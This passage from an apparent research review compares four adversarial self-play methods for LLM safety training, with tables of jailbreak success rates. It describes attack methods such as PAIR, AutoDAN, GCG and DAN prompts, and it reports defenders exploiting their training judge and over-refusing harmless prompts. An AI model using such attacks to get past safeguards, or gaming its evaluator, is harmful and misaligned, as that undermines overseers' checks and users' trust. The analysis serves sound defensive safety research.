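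The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it. A single model trained to imitate the mixture would also copy the failures of any bad checkpoint in it. A developer could test the single model by training new attackers against it and against the mixture, then comparing how often they succeed.

Starting from an idealised theorem was useful here. The theorem required a mixture of many models, which was impractical, but working out why the proof needed the mixture led to a weaker condition that one network can approximately meet.

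The bounds with error terms can guide design in a similar way. With a = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the limit on harmful responses is 26%, provided the judge labels the responses to that prompt correctly. Training ten times closer to equilibrium lowers the limit only to about 25%, while halving the attacker's shortfall lowers it to 18.5%. A developer with these numbers should improve the attacker first. In practice, δ and c are unknown, so developers can use the calculation to help set priorities but not to certify a model.

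## What the training experiments measured

Four studies trained attackers and defenders together and published results that can be compared with the theorems. Their methods are Self-RedTeam (Liu et al.), AdvGame (Paulus et al.), MAGIC (Wen et al.) and AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel et al.). All four studies trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, as a defender, but they used different attackers and judges.

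| Method | Defenders | Attacker | Judge in training | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B with and without its safety training | Same weights as the defender | WildGuard | Joint, 200 steps |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5 7B; Llama 3.1 8B | Separate model | Qwen2.5 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, comparing two answers | Joint, up to 1,000 steps |
| MAGIC | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B | Separate model, first fine-tuned on 20 rewriting strategies | Qwen3Guard | Alternating every 15 steps, 200 steps |
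| AdvGRPO | Qwen2.5 7B | Separate 7B or 14B model, first trained against a frozen defender | GPT-4.1 | Alternating every 10 steps |

MAGIC's objective includes a KL penalty, but Wen and colleagues set its weight to zero. The results on smooth attackers and KL-penalised games therefore don't apply to MAGIC.

Many of the results are attack success rates on fixed sets of prompts. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. HarmBench contains plain harmful requests and attacks that researchers computed in advance against other models. DAN is a set of jailbreaks from the internet that tell the model to ignore its rules. A low failure rate on these sets shows that a defence also works against attacks that didn't come from the red team used in training, but it can't show that training reached an equilibrium.

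### Safety gains and extra refusals

Self-RedTeam made all five models safer on WildJailbreak, though they still failed on between 21% and 54% of its harmful prompts.

| Defender | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Harmless prompts answered before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 99.2 | 96.9 |
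| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 21.4 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without safety training | 99.1 | 24.0 | 99.2 | 80.6 |

Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95%. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests, where the failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The average relative improvement was between 33% and 45% for the four models that already had safety training. Those four also answered slightly more of the requests in the XSTest prompt set that sound dangerous but are harmless.

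The reward penalises refusals but not unhelpful answers, so reinforcement learning alone cut Qwen2.5 14B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 38.1%, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

With private reasoning before each answer, Llama 3.1 8B also answered more harmless prompts but failed on more harmful ones. Trained without it, the model failed on 2.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and answered 52.8% of the harmless ones. With private reasoning, and still without the extra fine-tuning, the figures were 14.0% and 85.2%.

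### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Liu and colleagues argue that their theoretical guarantee no longer holds if either the attacker or the defender is kept fixed during training. To test whether this also produces a weaker defender, they compared self-play with training on fixed data, adding ordinary fine-tuning to both. With Qwen2.5 14B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time after training on fixed data and 37.2% after self-play.

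Self-play also did better on WildJailbreak for the other three models that started with safety training, but the rest of the results are mixed. Of nine measures of harmful responses, self-play did better on eight for Qwen2.5 3B and seven for 14B. It did better on only three for 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B, although where it did worse, the gap was usually less than one percentage point. The most consistent gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds, so those prompts were related to the training data.

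The comparison may not isolate the effect of adaptation either. The appendix suggests that the fixed data consisted of plain prompts, while the attacker in self-play rewrote half of its prompts. If so, part of the gain could come from training on disguised prompts of any kind, including ones written in advance.

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed data, because the attacker has to write its prompts during the run. With fine-tuning included, both methods took about three and a half hours on Llama 3.1 8B.

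Wen and colleagues ran a closer test of adaptation. They froze MAGIC's attacker after its initial fine-tuning, so it could still disguise requests but could no longer learn from the defender. They also trained a defender on plain harmful prompts with no attacker at all. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered (%) | XSTest harmless prompts answered (%) |
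|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Plain prompts only | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

Attacks succeeded more often against the full MAGIC defender than against the other two trained defenders. Wen and colleagues fairly emphasise that it balances safety and helpfulness better. But a less cautious defender would also answer more prompts, both harmful and harmless, so the table doesn't show that training against a learning attacker made the defender better at telling them apart.

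AdvGame's frozen-attacker test had the opposite result. Training the attacker instead of freezing it roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak. But AdvGame's frozen attacker had learned only the output format, while MAGIC's had been trained on 20 ways to disguise a request. It may be that the defender needs skilful attacks to train against, and that adapting the attacker further helps less once it is skilled.

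Attacker strength also affected the results in AdvGRPO. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7B attacker with a 14B one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. The share of harmless prompts answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, so some of this gain may again come from extra caution.

They also repeated their main training recipe with three random seeds, while most of the other comparisons of training methods have no such repeats. Attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Starting from an untrained attacker raised the average to 32.1%, but the standard deviation was then 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. Gaps of a few points between single runs in the other papers may also be due to random variation.

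In the theory of cycling, longer turns can push the players away from equilibrium. When one test switched between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten, the result was 22.9%, almost the same as with the main recipe. This is mild evidence that ten-step turns do no harm, but it doesn't show convergence, because all of these runs stopped at 300 steps and rewards in a longer example run kept fluctuating until about step 500.

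### Varied attacks and strong attacks

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen model, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, and it often changed the meaning of the seed prompt. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

This fits the game theory, since a defender that learns to stop one attack gives the attacker a reason to use another. But AdvGRPO's attacker also faced a learning defender and still settled on a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety may explain why their best defender failed on 24.0% of DAN prompts. So an adapting defender is not enough to keep attacks varied, and the training algorithm and rewards probably matter too.

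To measure the strength of attackers rather than their variety, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained them against a frozen GPT-4.1. Their 14B attacker, with up to five messages per conversation, succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 60.0% for the same model before training. Against three models it had not been trained against, it succeeded on 82% to 92.5% of requests across two benchmarks.

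Models without safety training did much worse as attackers. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed succeeded on only 14.0% of HarmBench requests in a single message. The equilibrium theorems assume an attacker that searches perfectly, and a model that is merely willing to attack falls far short of that.

### New attacks on the finished defenders

During Self-RedTeam's training, the defender's harmlessness rate settled near 100%. Liu and colleagues then attacked the finished models with three methods from outside the game. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after each reply. AutoDAN breeds readable jailbreaks by combining and mutating earlier ones. X-Teaming plans conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. Attack success before and after Self-RedTeam training was:

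| Defender | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) | X-Teaming (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

X-Teaming was tested on 50 harmful goals with ten attack plans each. Its success rate fell from 88% to 80%, or from 44 goals to 40. This result doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which covers only single prompts.

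PAIR and AutoDAN are more relevant because each produces a jailbreak that is a single readable prompt. If training had reached an exact equilibrium of its reward, the judge were correct, and the defender could handle every prompt, no such jailbreak would work. AutoDAN's jailbreaks worked for a third of its goals, so at least one of these conditions failed. Half of the prompts used to measure the harmlessness rate of nearly 100% were seeds that the attacker hadn't rewritten.

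Wen and colleagues repeated X-Teaming on Qwen2.5 7B with 158 goals and a larger attacker. At least one of ten plans worked for 94.9% of goals against the original model, 89.9% against the Self-RedTeam model and 85.4% against the MAGIC model. Individual plans succeeded 50.7%, 50.4% and 43.0% of the time, respectively, so Self-RedTeam made almost no difference to the typical multi-turn attempt.

Paulus and colleagues attacked three versions of Qwen2.5 7B with PAIR and two other methods. TAP searches a branching tree of possible prompts, while GCG uses the defender's gradients to build a string that often looks meaningless. They also used AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request. Attack success on HarmBench requests was:

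| Defender | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | GCG (%) | AdvGame's attacker (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame was far more robust than Self-RedTeam to readable attacks, but slightly less robust to GCG. This is consistent with AdvGame's training, which used only natural-language attacks.

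The table also allows a rough comparison of AdvGame's trained attacker with PAIR and TAP. On Qwen2.5 7B, neither method beat the trained attacker. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 12.8% of requests and the trained attacker on 9.7%, so the trained attacker missed at least some readable attacks at that budget. The three-point gap is only approximate because the methods use different numbers of attempts.

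Wen and colleagues suggest that MAGIC's training reaches an equilibrium. They used 320 HarmBench requests to test attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. The attacker improved at first, but its progress then slowed. This could mean that few good attacks remained or that the attacker had stopped finding those that did.

Their other results favour the second explanation. On 600 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, training raised the attacker's success rate against the original Qwen2.5 7B from 37.3% to 58.0%. Against MAGIC's own defender, however, the untrained attacker succeeded on 10.5% of requests and the trained one on 9.0%. At an equilibrium, no other attacker could do better than the trained one. The nine-request difference could be chance, but AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method that reuses strategies from earlier attempts, succeeded on 54.7%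 of HarmBench requests against the same kind of defender, compared with 75.0% against the original model.

### Separate weights, paired comparisons and averaging

Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both argue that one set of weights can't serve well as both attacker and defender. Their methods, which use separate weights, beat Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak. For Qwen2.5 7B, Paulus et al. report attack success rates of 8.5% with AdvGame and 41.1% with Self-RedTeam, while Wen et al. report 19.8% with MAGIC and 44.2% with Self-RedTeam.

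The systems in these comparisons differ in much more than the weights. AdvGame's runs could use up to 768 processor-hours (16 H200 processors for 48 hours), while a Self-RedTeam run takes 8 to 16 processor-hours. AdvGame also has a larger judge, a different payoff and a different learning algorithm. MAGIC's attacker gets initial training that Self-RedTeam's attacker does not.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses a version of AdvGame that learns from scalar scores, as Self-RedTeam does, but keeps separate weights and the general-sum payoff. The table shows this version alongside others for Qwen2.5 7B.

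| Method | HarmBench attack success (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with scalar rewards | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Main version with a scalar judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Main version without averaged models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Without averaged models, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three benchmarks, even though it still had separate weights. Separate weights may help, but they alone don't explain AdvGame's lead. A proper test of their effect would run the same training recipe twice, once with shared weights and once with separate weights.

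The judge's method also made a large difference. In the main version, the judge saw both answers together, while in the fourth row it scored each answer separately and the training code compared the scores. Separate scoring gave higher validation rewards during training but a worse defender, which Paulus and colleagues take as a sign that the models exploited the judge. The two runs used different judges for validation, so their rewards aren't directly comparable, but the benchmark results support this explanation.

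AdvGame did less well on Llama 3.1 8B. It answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8% for the original model, and failed on 42.0% of DAN prompts, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. But it preserved general ability better than Self-RedTeam. It scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 29.9% for the original model and 13.1% for the Self-RedTeam model that Paulus and colleagues trained themselves using the published code.

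That Self-RedTeam model may be a weak baseline. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their own version. The two evaluations used different judges, but the 21-point gap suggests that the training also differed.

### The same defender, different scores

Liu and colleagues report that the PAIR attack succeeds 18.5% of the time against the Qwen2.5 7B model trained with Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues report 31.9% and Paulus and colleagues report 37.2%, both from tests of published checkpoints. Different attack settings and judges can therefore change the reported success rate by as much as the difference between two defences.

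*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares AdvGRPO and AdvGame using HarmBench scores from different judges. Both score 4.7%, but Bullwinkel and colleagues scored AdvGRPO with the benchmark's recommended classifier and copied AdvGame's score from the AdvGame paper, which used GPT-4o as the judge. The two papers also report different scores for the original Qwen2.5 7B, 18.8% and 31.6%, so the equal final scores don't show that the defences are equally good.

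The improvement measured in MAGIC depended heavily on which model was the judge. On HarmBench's plain requests, Qwen2.5 7B's failure rate fell from 25.0% to 1.9% after MAGIC training when Qwen3Guard was the judge, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% when GPT-4o was. The two judges' rates were nearly the same for the original model, but GPT-4o's rate for the trained model was about seven times Qwen3Guard's.

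MAGIC's defender may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, which was also its training judge, but that can't fully explain the gap between the Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o results. Self-RedTeam's defender trained with WildGuard and has a similar gap, with 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may miss the same kinds of harm, or GPT-4o may be stricter about the answers that trained defenders give. Settling this would require human labels on those answers.

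### A game with an exact score

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested several defences for Go programs, including repeated training against adversaries. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat the programs that used them. Go is zero-sum and its rules decide who has won, so neither judge error nor a non-zero-sum payoff can explain this result. The likelier causes are limited coverage of possible attacks and a failure to generalise from the attacks seen in training.

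In tests with stronger adaptive attackers in 2025 and 2026, many published defences for language models gave much less protection than their original evaluations had suggested.

### Quantities missing from the results

The four studies' main results don't include the test that defeated the Go programs, in which a new attacker trains against the finished defender, so they don't measure exploitability directly. PAIR, TAP and GCG give some indication of it, but none trains an attacker's weights against the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues already have a suitable procedure, which they used on GPT-4.1.

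The studies also don't report regret over training. Wen and colleagues' tests of attackers and defenders from different stages nearly provide the data needed to estimate external regret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer saves three defenders, whose losses against the attackers from their own stages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the last defender would have lost 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1 against those attackers, and no other saved defender does better, the average regret is 0.233 − 0.083 = 0.15. The true figure could be higher, because an unsaved defender might have done better. Estimating policy regret would require new training runs.

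The attacker's mixing time is missing too, since none of the four studies trains attackers with different histories against the same defender.
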